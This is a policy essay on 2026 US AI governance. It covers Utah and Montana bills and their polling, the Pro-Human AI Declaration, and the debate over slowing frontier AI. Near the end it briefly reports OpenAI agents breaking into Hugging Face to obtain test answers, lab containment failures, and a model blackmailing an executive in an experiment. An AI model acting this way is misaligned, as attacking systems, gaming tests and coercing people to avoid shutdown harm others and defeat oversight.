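Supporters of all three bills cited polls with near-unanimous results. Wisor said that 91 per cent of Republicans and 91 per cent of Democrats in Utah supported HB 286. His figures evidently came from the poll in Fiefia's press release, which found 90 per cent support overall, including 76 per cent strongly in favour. The Institute for Family Studies identifies the pollster as Public Opinion Strategies. The Tennessee figures come from UCBJ's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths*.

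| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Opinion Strategies, Utah | Not given in the press release | Making AI developers adopt "safety and security protocols to manage critical risks and protect children" | 90% |
| Anchor Research, Tennessee, February 2026 | 503 likely voters | Legislation requiring the same, in the same words | 88% |
| Institute for Family Studies, Utah, December 2025 | More than 500 voters, within a national poll of 6,200 | States' right to regulate AI | 63% of Republicans, 68% of Democrats |

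The Tennessee sample of 503 people was large enough, giving a margin of error of about three points either way on a result of 88 per cent. But the question has at least three faults.

The question asks about protecting children and "critical risks" together. Someone who cares about only one of these will still say yes, so the answers cannot show how much support there is for regulating frontier models, which was the part the White House wanted to remove.

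The wording also mentions benefits but no drawbacks, and hardly anyone opposes protecting children when asked that way. An opponent could ask an equally slanted question, such as whether Utah should pass its own AI rules if they might slow American companies competing with China, and would probably find much less support among the same voters.

It also leaves out the main dispute, which was whether a state should make these rules or leave them to Washington. The Institute for Family Studies came closer to asking about that and found 63 per cent support among Republicans, 28 points lower than Wisor's figure. That is still a solid majority, and it is the more useful result for a Republican legislator in Utah. The difference between the parties in that poll means little, because a sample of 500 in such a Republican state might include only 100 to 150 Democrats, too few to measure their support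 within about eight points.

The institute wanted the bill to pass too, and some of its other questions favoured its side. It asked voters whether they agreed with statements from five public figures, without naming them. These included Pope Leo's call for AI that reflects "justice, solidarity, and a genuine reverence for life" and Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created. Only 23 per cent agreed with Andreessen, but more would surely have agreed with a modest statement of AI's benefits. To its credit, the institute published the statements in full, so readers can judge them.

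Commissioned polls can mislead even when every question is fair, because a group that pays for several can publish the most favourable result and keep the others private. They are also a poor measure of how strongly people feel. A voter may back a bill when a pollster describes it and never think of it again, so a legislator loses nothing by letting it fail. Utah's House leaders seem to have reasoned this way about a bill with 90 per cent support.

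### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, had already passed a law protecting Bitcoin miners before he introduced Montana's Right to Compute Act in January 2025. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it that April. Boeh (2025) writes in *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* that the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana, "had a hand in the drafting". Boeh was writing for a think tank that considers the institute a friend, but no one appears to dispute the claim.

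The act applies when government restricts people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes in a way that infringes their rights to property and free expression. Such a restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) identifies this as strict scrutiny, the test American courts use for limits on the most basic rights. Under this test, the government bears the burden of proof and usually loses.

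The text of the law, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), defines computational resources to include almost anything that processes data, from hardware to machine learning. It binds the state and its local governments but has no effect on federal rules. It lists four examples of a compelling interest:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy;
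- dealing with fraud and deception;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing nuisances from data centres.

The list does not include catastrophic risk from frontier models, but it is not exhaustive, and a court would probably accept preventing mass deaths as an interest of the highest order. The state would find it harder to prove, before any catastrophe had happened, that a particular rule was necessary. Free-market and safety-focused groups have disagreed about the burden of proof since the first arguments over superintelligence, and Montana's law settles the matter in the free-market groups' favour. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) recommends the act to other states for that reason.

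A Montana version of HB 286 might pass the test, since a duty to publish a safety plan does not obviously stop anyone from using a computer. A licence requirement for training large models would be much less likely to pass, because the act covers permits, tests and conditions. But the act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or make an exception. New Hampshire legislators had proposed putting the right in their state constitution, which would be harder to undo.

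The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for mostly conservative state legislators, turned the act into an "essentially identical" model bill, according to the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. Thierer told the same publication that he had not helped write the original act, though he had argued for the general idea for 34 years. ALEC (2026) put the model bill first in its AI policy guide for states.

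New Hampshire's House unanimously approved its own right to compute bill in early 2026, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026). That vote is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the unanimous votes in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee. Legislators have voted unanimously for transparency about AI risk in one state and for a near-ban on restricting AI in another, which suggests that many of them did not yet have firm views on either.

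### The infrastructure clause

The Montana act also places one duty on people who use AI. Operators must have a risk management policy if a "critical" AI system wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure, such as a power plant or water system. This looks like a safety idea in a free-market law, though the bill Zolnikov introduced, also titled the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), supports that reading much better than the enacted law does.

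| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any that control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly | Only those that make, or are a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", with a long list of exclusions |
| Human control | Operators must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | Must include a plan for running without the AI; operators review and test it every year | Must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework; operators write it after deploying the system |
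| Compelling interest listed | Making sure that people can shut the AI down and take back control | Making sure that the operator develops a policy |

The original clause directly addressed loss of control. It would have required an operator to be able to take back control of a power plant from a malfunctioning AI, and to practise running the plant without AI. The legislature removed all of this, but some accounts missed the change. Western Montana News, for example, reported that the new law included a shutdown mechanism and compulsory annual reviews.

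The remaining requirement is weak. The act sets no deadline for writing the policy and no penalty for failing to, and it doesn't require operators to test the policy or show it to anyone. A plan prepared under federal rules satisfies the requirement. The act doesn't define "consequential decision", and it excludes technology that answers questions or generates content in natural language if that technology is subject to a policy against unlawful uses. The exclusion was presumably meant for ordinary chatbots, but a plant operator that relied on a language model for advice might try to use it. The policy clause also cites one of its recommended standards as "ISO/IEC 4200", evidently meaning ISO/IEC 42001, and the error remains in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

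The shutdown duty may have come from the AI safety debate. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which had its own shutdown requirement, four months before Zolnikov introduced his bill, and the preamble to Montana's bill mentions industry leaders' fears that powerful computing could endanger the public. But SB 1047 put the duty on the developer of a frontier model, whereas Montana's bill put it on whoever ran the power plant. Nobody has explained where the clause came from, and an engineer with no concern about AI safety might ask for the same switch, because industrial plants have long needed manual controls for when automatic ones fail.

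At most, then, a free-market bill included a safety idea whose substance was removed before the bill became law. The clause may have helped the act's supporters more than people worried about AI, because supporters could use it to show that a right to compute was compatible with some precautions. ALEC's model follows the enacted law, so states that adopt it will probably require a written policy but not the ability to switch the system off.

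## The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The frontier AI bills in Utah and Nebraska gained support from family and church groups by pairing catastrophic risk with child safety. The Future of Life Institute tried a broader version of this pairing nationally. In January 2026 it brought about 90 conservatives, progressives, trade unionists and religious leaders to a hotel in New Orleans, and on 4 March it published the resulting declaration.

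The institute is the advocacy group behind the 2015 open letter on AI research and the 2023 call for a pause. The best-known signatories of those letters were scientists and technology executives. For the declaration, the institute approached organisations outside the field, many of which had members or congregations that politicians would pay attention to.

### The meeting in New Orleans

Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, sent the invitations. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that guests did not learn who else was coming until they walked into the room. An earlier meeting in Manhattan had tested whether such a mix of people could work together.

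The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that companies' views tended to dominate such events because of their size and money. The institute had invited people from the industry to its 2017 Asilomar conference in California. That conference produced 23 principles, more optimistic than the declaration's, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed.

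Richardson, a religious participant, describes in *Keep the Future Human* how the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, opened the New Orleans meeting. Aguirre praised AI as a tool for medicine and education but said that companies had begun a "race to replace" people, and he asked for a declaration by the end of the meeting. Participants then discussed wealth and power, human dignity, and privacy. Some saw unions as a check on the companies. Others argued that being a person depends on vulnerability and love as well as reason, so a machine that reasons better than people is still not a person.

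NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026) reports that the coalition drafted the text over several gatherings before ratifying it at a meeting in New Orleans. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft it but could not attend the meeting. Every principle won the approval of at least 94 per cent of those present. But the institute had chosen the guests, and people who opposed regulating AI had little reason to come.

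### Thirty-three principles

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a preamble, which the institute wrote itself, and 33 principles in five parts:

- "Keeping Humans in Charge" has seven principles, including off-switches for powerful systems and outside review of highly autonomous ones before anyone develops them.
- "Avoiding Concentration of Power" has six. They oppose monopolies and bailouts, and call for democratic support before AI transforms work.
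- "Protecting the Human Experience" has seven, on children, family life, labels for AI-generated content and chatbots that foster dependence.
- "Human Agency and Liberty" has six. They cover privacy, free speech and religious practice, and rule out legal personhood for AI.
- "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies" has seven, including legal liability for developers and criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

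The most radical principle would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The declaration does not define superintelligence or specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

Signers commit only to "the spirit" of the principles, which gives them a lot of latitude. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, is now one of the four names at the top of the list, even though the institute had kept companies out of the meeting. In November 2025 he announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He may believe that his version would meet the declaration's conditions, but under the superintelligence principle, developers should wait until others believe this too.

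### Who signed and who did not

More than 40 organisations backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* at its launch, and its website now shows 908 people and 313 organisations as signers. The better-known names are more informative than these totals, which mean little because anyone can apply through an online form. An early list of signers, which appeared with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), includes a travel guide and a sports photography website, and names several people more than once.

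| Camp | Organisations | People signing as individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | Encode, ControlAI, PauseAI, Alliance for Secure AI | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn, Malo Bourgon of MIRI |
| Social conservative and religious | Institute for Family Studies, Congress of Christian Leaders | Ryan T. Anderson, president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center; Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals |
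| Populist right | Humans First | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| Labour | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | Randi Weingarten |
| Progressive and consumer | Public Citizen, Common Cause, Progressive Democrats of America | Ralph Nader; Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of AI Now |
| Centrist and security | None of the major institutes | Susan Rice, a former national security adviser; Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology; one Brookings fellow |

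Most of the policy institutes on the list come from the camps that already distrusted AI companies. The Institute for Family Studies signed as an organisation, and Michael Toscano, who directs its technology work, also signed personally. Anderson signed as an individual, not on behalf of the Ethics and Public Policy Center. The Future of Life Institute first told reporters that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had signed, then corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

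The signatories do not include the free-market groups Cato, the R Street Institute and the American Enterprise Institute. Also missing are ITIF and the three institutes that did most of the early work on AI and security, RAND, CNAS and CSET. Brookings is absent too, but it takes no institutional positions, so its scholars can sign only for themselves. The free-market groups would have had to accept broad liability for developers and government review before development begins, which is close to the opposite of permissionless innovation. Cato and R Street may never have had to decide whether to sign, since the Future of Life Institute's page for the New Orleans meeting lists nobody from either group.

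The same page lists staff from the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the progressive Roosevelt Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, none of which is among the early signers. Their reasons are not public, but a Heritage analyst had attacked "doomer AI standards" in 2025, and the declaration's first part contains several rules of that kind.

Some signers had ties to the organiser, the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn co-founded it and has also funded Encode and the Institute for Family Studies. A staff member of the Federation of American Scientists signed in a personal capacity, and the federation's *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* (2026) acknowledges more than a year of support from the organiser. The unions and evangelical leaders are better evidence of a broad coalition, because they brought their own members and had no obvious need for the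 organiser's money.

### Where the principles came from

The safety movement supplied most of the declaration's first part. The principle on superintelligence repeats, almost word for word, a statement the institute published in 2025. Another principle would forbid systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown, behaviours that Bostrom and MIRI had warned about for more than a decade.

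The declaration's demands on companies draw most clearly on consumer and labour politics. Developers would be liable for defects, as the makers of other products are, and could not blame the AI for what it did. An AI system doing the work of a doctor, lawyer or therapist would be held to the same duties to clients as a human professional. The declaration's opposition to monopolies and bailouts also belongs to this tradition, though many populist conservatives share that opposition.

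The third part mostly reflects social conservatives' concerns. It opposes AI that supplants "family, friendship, faith communities, and local connections", and asserts that children have a "right to grow" without companies stunting their development. It also demands that companies test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts, as drug makers test medicines. This demand also reflects the campaigns of bereaved parents, several of whom signed the declaration.

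These labels can mislead. The 2017 Asilomar principles, which technology executives endorsed, included nearly the same sentence as "Shared Prosperity", even though it looks like something a union would have asked for. They also included close versions of the sentences on choosing whether to delegate decisions to AI and on finding out why a system caused harm. The institute therefore brought more of the text with it than the list of partners suggests, and some partners accepted principles that already suited them.

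The declaration's most notable omission is discrimination. None of its 33 principles mentions bias in hiring, policing or public benefits, which had been the main progressive complaint about AI since 2016. Leaving it out probably made the text easier for conservatives to sign. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute raised the issue in a separate statement, calling for protection of workers' civil rights.

### One text, several reasons

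The declaration is the clearest example so far of agreement on policy without agreement on reasons. Toscano, quoted in Hardin's press release *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". In its statement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute instead treats work as essential to human dignity. It asks for stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in how companies develop AI, and warns against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. The campaign group Ekō collects signatures for the same text, but in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) it presents the problem as billionaires such as Musk and Altman using the world as a laboratory.

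People can support the ban on legal personhood for AI for different reasons, without agreeing on what a person is. A religious conservative can support it out of a belief that only humans have the moral standing of a human. A consumer lawyer might want to stop companies from shifting blame onto a machine that has no money to pay damages. A safety researcher might worry that a system with legal rights would be harder to switch off.

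Stix and Maas advised tying such agreements to a specific measure, which only some of the principles offer. A committee could debate a ban on AI personhood or a duty to label AI-generated content, but "creating authentic value" is too vague for that.

Weingarten joined more to gain political influence than because of the declaration's wording. She told Nguyen that her union could push for child safety on its own, but that legislators would feel more pressure from several unions acting with religious organisations and allies from the other side of politics. She called this a "key demanding coalition". Its members can remain political opponents as long as they make the same demand.

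Working across party lines seems to be harder inside one organisation. Humans First began with a cross-party meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that exactly a month later the organisation announced it was becoming a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran.

The Future of Life Institute has also sought support beyond the declaration. In February it started an advertising campaign, worth up to $8 million, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Five days after publishing the declaration, it announced a partnership with Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, to train crisis counsellors and give residents a form for reporting harm from AI. As a charity, the institute cannot endorse candidates.

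### The poll

The institute had also commissioned Tavern Research to survey 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February. On the main question, 80 per cent chose a statement in favour of human control and 10 per cent chose the alternative. Trump voters preferred human control by 73 per cent to 14, and 89 per cent of Harris voters preferred it.

The comparison unfairly favored the first statement, which combined AI that serves people, humans in charge, protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. The second offered fast progress, few heavy rules, safety through engineering, and markets deciding what works, but did not mention new medicines or staying ahead of China.

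In another pair, respondents were asked whether AI should replace meaningful relationships or be free to serve as "tutors, coaches, or companions". Many parents might welcome an AI maths tutor but object to an AI girlfriend, and they could not give that answer.

Voters also rated some principles one at a time, and 69 per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, while 9 per cent disagreed and more than a fifth had no view either way. The question is simpler than the pairs, but people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, and few would say that companies should build superintelligence before scientists think it is safe.

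The stated margin of error is 4.7 points, compared with about 3 for a simple random sample of that size, because weighting the answers to match the electorate reduced the survey's precision to roughly that of a simple random sample of 435 people. The larger margin hardly matters when the gap is 70 points. The institute's claim that the results give policymakers a "clear mandate" is a bigger problem, because the survey included no questions about what voters would give up for these principles or whether the principles would affect their vote.

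### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

The declaration does not mention China. That omission helped people sign it, but they could not avoid the subject once they had to propose a policy. On 15 September 2026 the institute held an all-day "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke. Several hundred people attended, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) lists other speakers, including actors, clergy and parents of children who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Axios reported that a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, would also take part.

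Both men attacked the power of technology companies. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue, and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Their proposals had much less in common:

| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| China | A treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | "Quarantine" every part of the AI industry from the Communist Party, starting with chips |
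| How to act at home | A law, which he was about to introduce | An executive order or similar action, because Congress would take too long |

*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) describes this as the limit of the new alliance. Safety-focused groups and China hawks have the same disagreement over whether to cooperate with Beijing, and Bannon wanted the quarantine in place before any domestic regulation.

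Both plans also needed President Trump's support. Two days earlier, he had told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that warnings from the industry were exaggerated. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that companies should be responsible for policing safety and that rushing a law through Congress would lose the race to China, an argument the institute's poll had left out.

### From principles to bills

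No bill before Congress adopts all 33 principles. The bill closest to the principle on superintelligence is the one that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that it would also pause the development of advanced AI systems and create a new federal department. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) points out that the bill's ban would be permanent. The declaration would lift its ban once scientists and the public were satisfied. A conservative who signed the declaration has not agreed to a permanent ban or to a new cabinet department.

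The three bills that would let the Commerce Department block dangerous models fit the declaration's call for independent oversight with authority to prohibit. This is weak evidence that the declaration influenced the bills, because RAND's Jeff Alstott had proposed a similar power to the Senate in 2023.

One objection is that the declaration is too broad to legislate. It does not specify which agency would enforce the principles, which companies they would cover or whether states could go further, although that last question had divided Congress for most of a year. Some principles could also conflict, such as a rule against AI that curtails free speech and rules on what chatbots may say to their users. The Project Liberty Institute noted beside its signature that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they can become policy.

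The coalition replies that a declaration serves a different purpose. Weingarten said that people who want to force a government to act should start with a statement of principles, and the organisers hoped to show how many different groups opposed unregulated AI. In May they published a longer roadmap on questions the declaration had left open, including what human control requires technically and how liability should work. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of vagueness, but as the coalition's proposals become more detailed, its members can rely less on agreeing with their general spirit.

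Other critics reject the aim itself. Dawn reported that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the institute's work as "doomerism" and say it would slow innovation and help China. Clearer wording would not win them over, because a precise ban on superintelligence would worry them more than a vague one.

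## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

The Future of Life Institute kept AI companies out of its meeting in New Orleans, but on 28 July 2026, nearly five months after the declaration came out, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

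Nearly 1,400 people had signed by mid-September, when a resignation made the subject national news. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic because he believed the company was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and stayed there, called Coxon "correct" and put the chance of a species-ending catastrophe above 10 per cent. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down through regulation and voluntary cooperation between companies. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

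President Trump replied on Truth Social the same day that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT", and in later posts he called AI risk a "HOAX". Nicastro, a conservative who disagrees with Trump on this, describes how the president's allies settled on beating China as their main argument and blamed effective altruists for the alarm, much as Nvidia had done in its campaign against the GAIN AI Act.

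David Sacks, who now chairs Trump's council of science advisers, made a narrower claim. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Sacks said the hoax was the idea that AI would end civilization "within a very short amount of time". This is consistent with Sacks having earlier acknowledged a "nonzero risk" of uncontrollable AI. But it does not answer Hubinger, who had not predicted extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten expects civilization to survive and still has good reason to want precautions.

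Vice President JD Vance told companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop or build defences against it. Amodei's proposal was meant for a situation in which that advice fails because a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors. Each company may then continue even if all of them would prefer to slow down together.

### Disagreement at Brookings

Think tanks had to decide whether the danger from AI was real and whether the government should slow development because of it. Writers at Brookings gave several answers over eighteen months.

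Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* (2025) took existential risk from AI seriously but approved of governments' loss of interest in it at that year's Paris summit. It argued that because resources were limited, policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks while making sure they understood the existential one. In February 2026, another Brookings article went further and defended chip sales to China, partly on the grounds that AI progress had plateaued.

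By the summer, Brookings was publishing calls for legislation. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) complained in July that leaders had swung between promoting AI, leaving companies to regulate themselves, and demanding strict approval before companies could widely deploy powerful systems. They wanted Congress to act swiftly, but on rules that were international in scope and gave civil society a say. They argued mainly that many Americans do not trust AI and that the industry cannot flourish without their trust. A law based on this reasoning would not necessarily slow AI development.

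In September, scholars from across Brookings discussed the risks of AI and the regulation needed to prevent them in *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* The same month, Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) raised the possibility that existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats, in a discussion between Thomas Wright, Kyle Chan and Elham Tabassi, who had worked on AI risk at NIST.

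The evidence that catastrophic risk overshadows other AI harms is mixed. Biden's 2023 order dealt at length with workers and civil rights as well as frontier models, and the Utah and Nebraska bills combined catastrophic risk with child safety. The Pro-Human AI Declaration gives more support to the concern, because it left out discrimination altogether. The 2025 advice to separate urgent problems such as cybersecurity from loss of control also became harder to follow in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the attack involved both.

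Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was less concerned with how fast companies developed AI than with who made the decisions. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he argued that frontier developers' decisions had to serve the public interest. In October, he objected on the same grounds to an accord between Trump and the AI companies, writing in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it left the companies to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

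OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack supports Wheeler's premise, because the company set the limits of the outside investigation. The best reply to Wheeler is that officials know less about frontier models than the companies do. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that legislators "really can't do it without members of the industry". Officials' lack of knowledge is a reason to consult companies, but it doesn't justify letting them decide what inspectors may look at.

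### Would an AI have a reason to harm people?

Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *The Essential Reason AI Will Not Kill Us* (2026) that an AI "loosed on the world" would have no reason or impulse to harm people.

Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* gives an older version of this idea. It argues that animals evolved a survival instinct and, with it, an urge to dominate, and that AI has neither because it did not have to evolve. This is a good reason not to assume that machines will be ambitious or cruel. But it addresses only impulses, and Harper also needs to show that an AI would have no reason to cause harm.

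Safety researchers have always given reasons for their case. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a passage that Skeptic quoted, that an AI need neither love nor hate you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". On this view, an AI would harm people because they are in the way of some other goal, as a builder harms wildlife when clearing a field. In 2016, Robert Atkinson of ITIF had made a mistake similar to Harper's.

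The reply to Atkinson was theoretical in 2016, but there is now evidence from real systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, not out of hostility toward the company. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before an event in August. In the blackmail experiment that Jack Clark described to Congress, Anthropic's model threatened the executive. It may have reasoned that it could not do its job if it was switched off, or it may have imitated stories about people in similar situations.

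This evidence refutes the claim that AI would have no reason to do harm, but it is far from showing that AI will kill everyone. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack and switched off their usual safety filters. The blackmail took place in a fictional company, and no one was hurt. Harper could instead argue that such harm will stay small enough for people to notice and correct. That view is more plausible than the one he published, but it depends on how capable the models become and how well people can monitor them, and an argument about motives can't settle either question.

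Harper's argument also does not cover misuse. If someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, the person supplies the motive. Much of the legislation before Congress is about this danger, and the case for that legislation would hold even if Harper were entirely right.

### The case for a light touch

In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), Harper's colleague James Pethokoukis argues that some people in every political camp dislike the risk and disruption of a dynamic market economy, so they were bound to call for a permanent ban on superintelligence. The abundance movement is mostly centre-left and wants government to make it easier to build things, and Pethokoukis evidently expected it to be more welcoming of AI.

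He may be right about some supporters of a ban, but people can have a bad reason for believing something true. His explanation also doesn't fit the leading advocates of a slowdown well. Amodei, Altman and Musk have made fortunes from disruptive technology, and most signatories of the July letter work on it every day. A sceptic could more plausibly point to self-interest, since a slowdown might protect today's leaders from new competitors. That would apply more to the executives than to employees whose pay depends on their company's growth.

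Pethokoukis has a stronger case against the specific policy he names, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Under that bill, the country would give up any benefits of superintelligence even if researchers later found a way to make it safe. Neither Amodei's slowdown nor the declaration's conditional ban would do that. Pethokoukis does not seem to doubt that very powerful AI is possible, since a week earlier he had published an article titled "Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

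The Cato Institute's advice changed less than its circumstances did. In June, a Cato writer restated four principles for light-touch policy from 2023 and still believed they would let entrepreneurs flourish (Cato Institute, 2026). In November, after the elections, Londono advised the new Congress to write light-touch rules that addressed "core concerns" and could survive Trump's veto.

In the Washington Examiner, Londono accepted that more powerful models would bring additional risks. But he thought that if the administration abandoned its approach now, it would probably impose even harsher rules when those models arrived. He argued that responding to every advance with panic and heavier regulation hardly amounts to a policy.

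That is a fair criticism of improvised rules, but it is less persuasive against rules that set out in advance what a developer must do once a model reaches a given level of ability. Such rules also become stricter as models improve, but they don't depend on panic, and companies know what to expect. Developers' own safety frameworks already work this way. To oppose such rules, Londono would have to object to the thresholds themselves or to government enforcing them. Whether a light touch can handle the core concerns depends on whether they include loss of control, which general laws would mostly address too late.

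The R Street Institute published a more relaxed response to Coxon's resignation on 18 September. In his newspaper column *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), Steven Greenhut warned readers against taking their ideas about AI from dystopian films. The "yet" in the headline makes it a claim about timing, which is a larger concession than Harper makes.

Many of these writers disagree about how quickly AI will progress. In a briefing book for policymakers, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) explained how these expectations lead to different views on regulation. People who expect superintelligence soon may think that AI systems carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks beyond human control require a "revolutionary regulatory approach". People who expect slower progress can take the same danger seriously and still prefer ordinary rules, introduced gradually.

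### Slowing down with China in the race

Guthrie objected mainly that China would not follow. He called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit American companies and expect China to do the same out of altruism. Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the House version of Sanders's bill, replied in effect that neither country could win. "It's an arms race that we need to end," he said. He wanted the United States to lead on AI diplomacy as well as on the technology.

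Guthrie is right that goodwill would be a poor basis for an agreement. But the July letter asked for an international effort on tools for slowing AI, and nobody can enforce an agreement they can't check. Casar's bill also has a problem, because it would pause advanced development in the United States first, and China might prefer to catch up before negotiating.

The effect of a delay depends on its length and on the size of the American lead. If Chinese developers are six months behind, a two-month delay for testing uses up a third of the lead, while an indefinite pause uses up all of it. The dispute over slowing down is therefore partly about whether to give up some of the lead that chip controls are meant to protect. The FAS briefing book contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a few countries could control, whereas AI spreads quickly among states, companies and other groups. That spread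 makes it hard to keep anyone from getting existing models. But training the next frontier model still takes chips that only a few companies can make, so a slowdown at the frontier is easier to enforce than a general ban on AI.

Security institutes mostly avoided saying whether to slow down. CSIS hosted the August event on containment failures with LawAI, which covered their technical causes and how policymakers might respond. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, gave the main speech. FAS's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes an earlier forum in the Capitol, held with the Future of Life Institute, that looked for "no-regrets" measures, meaning steps worth taking whichever forecast turns out to be right, against misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities and loss of control. This approach suits an institute whose audience disagrees about the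 pace of AI, but it leaves out the hardest decision, whether to slow down, because the country would regret doing so if the danger turned out to be small.

### The letter of 16 September

Progressives and social conservatives made their clearest statement jointly, in a letter to the leaders of the Senate on 16 September. Twenty organisations and five individuals signed the letter, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI 2026). They included the Institute for Family Studies, progressive groups such as Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action, and safety-focused groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute. The signatories agreed that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

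For progressives, this was a considerable change from the argument that talk of extinction helps the industry. The letter was worded in a way they could accept, presenting frontier AI as a dangerous product whose makers have broken the public's trust, which is a familiar consumer complaint. The Institute for Family Studies had usually emphasized children, but the letter mentions chatbot rules for children only near the end, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". AI Now, DAIR and the Center for American Progress did not sign, and neither did any free-market think tank.

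The signatories did not ask the Senate to slow AI development as such. They set three minimum conditions for a bill:

- the government, not the companies, sets binding safety standards;
- independent evaluators examine advanced models, and audits are compulsory;
- states remain free to pass stronger laws.

The first condition rests on the premise that companies cannot set their own safety rules. In February, one signatory, the Secure AI Project, had told Nebraska legislators nearly the opposite, arguing that legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules and that developers should write their own. The two positions are compatible if a federal agency can hire experts that a state legislature cannot. But the summer's incidents probably mattered too. A published plan that companies had to follow looked like a significant advance in February, and by September the same groups considered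 it too little.

### The Senate draft

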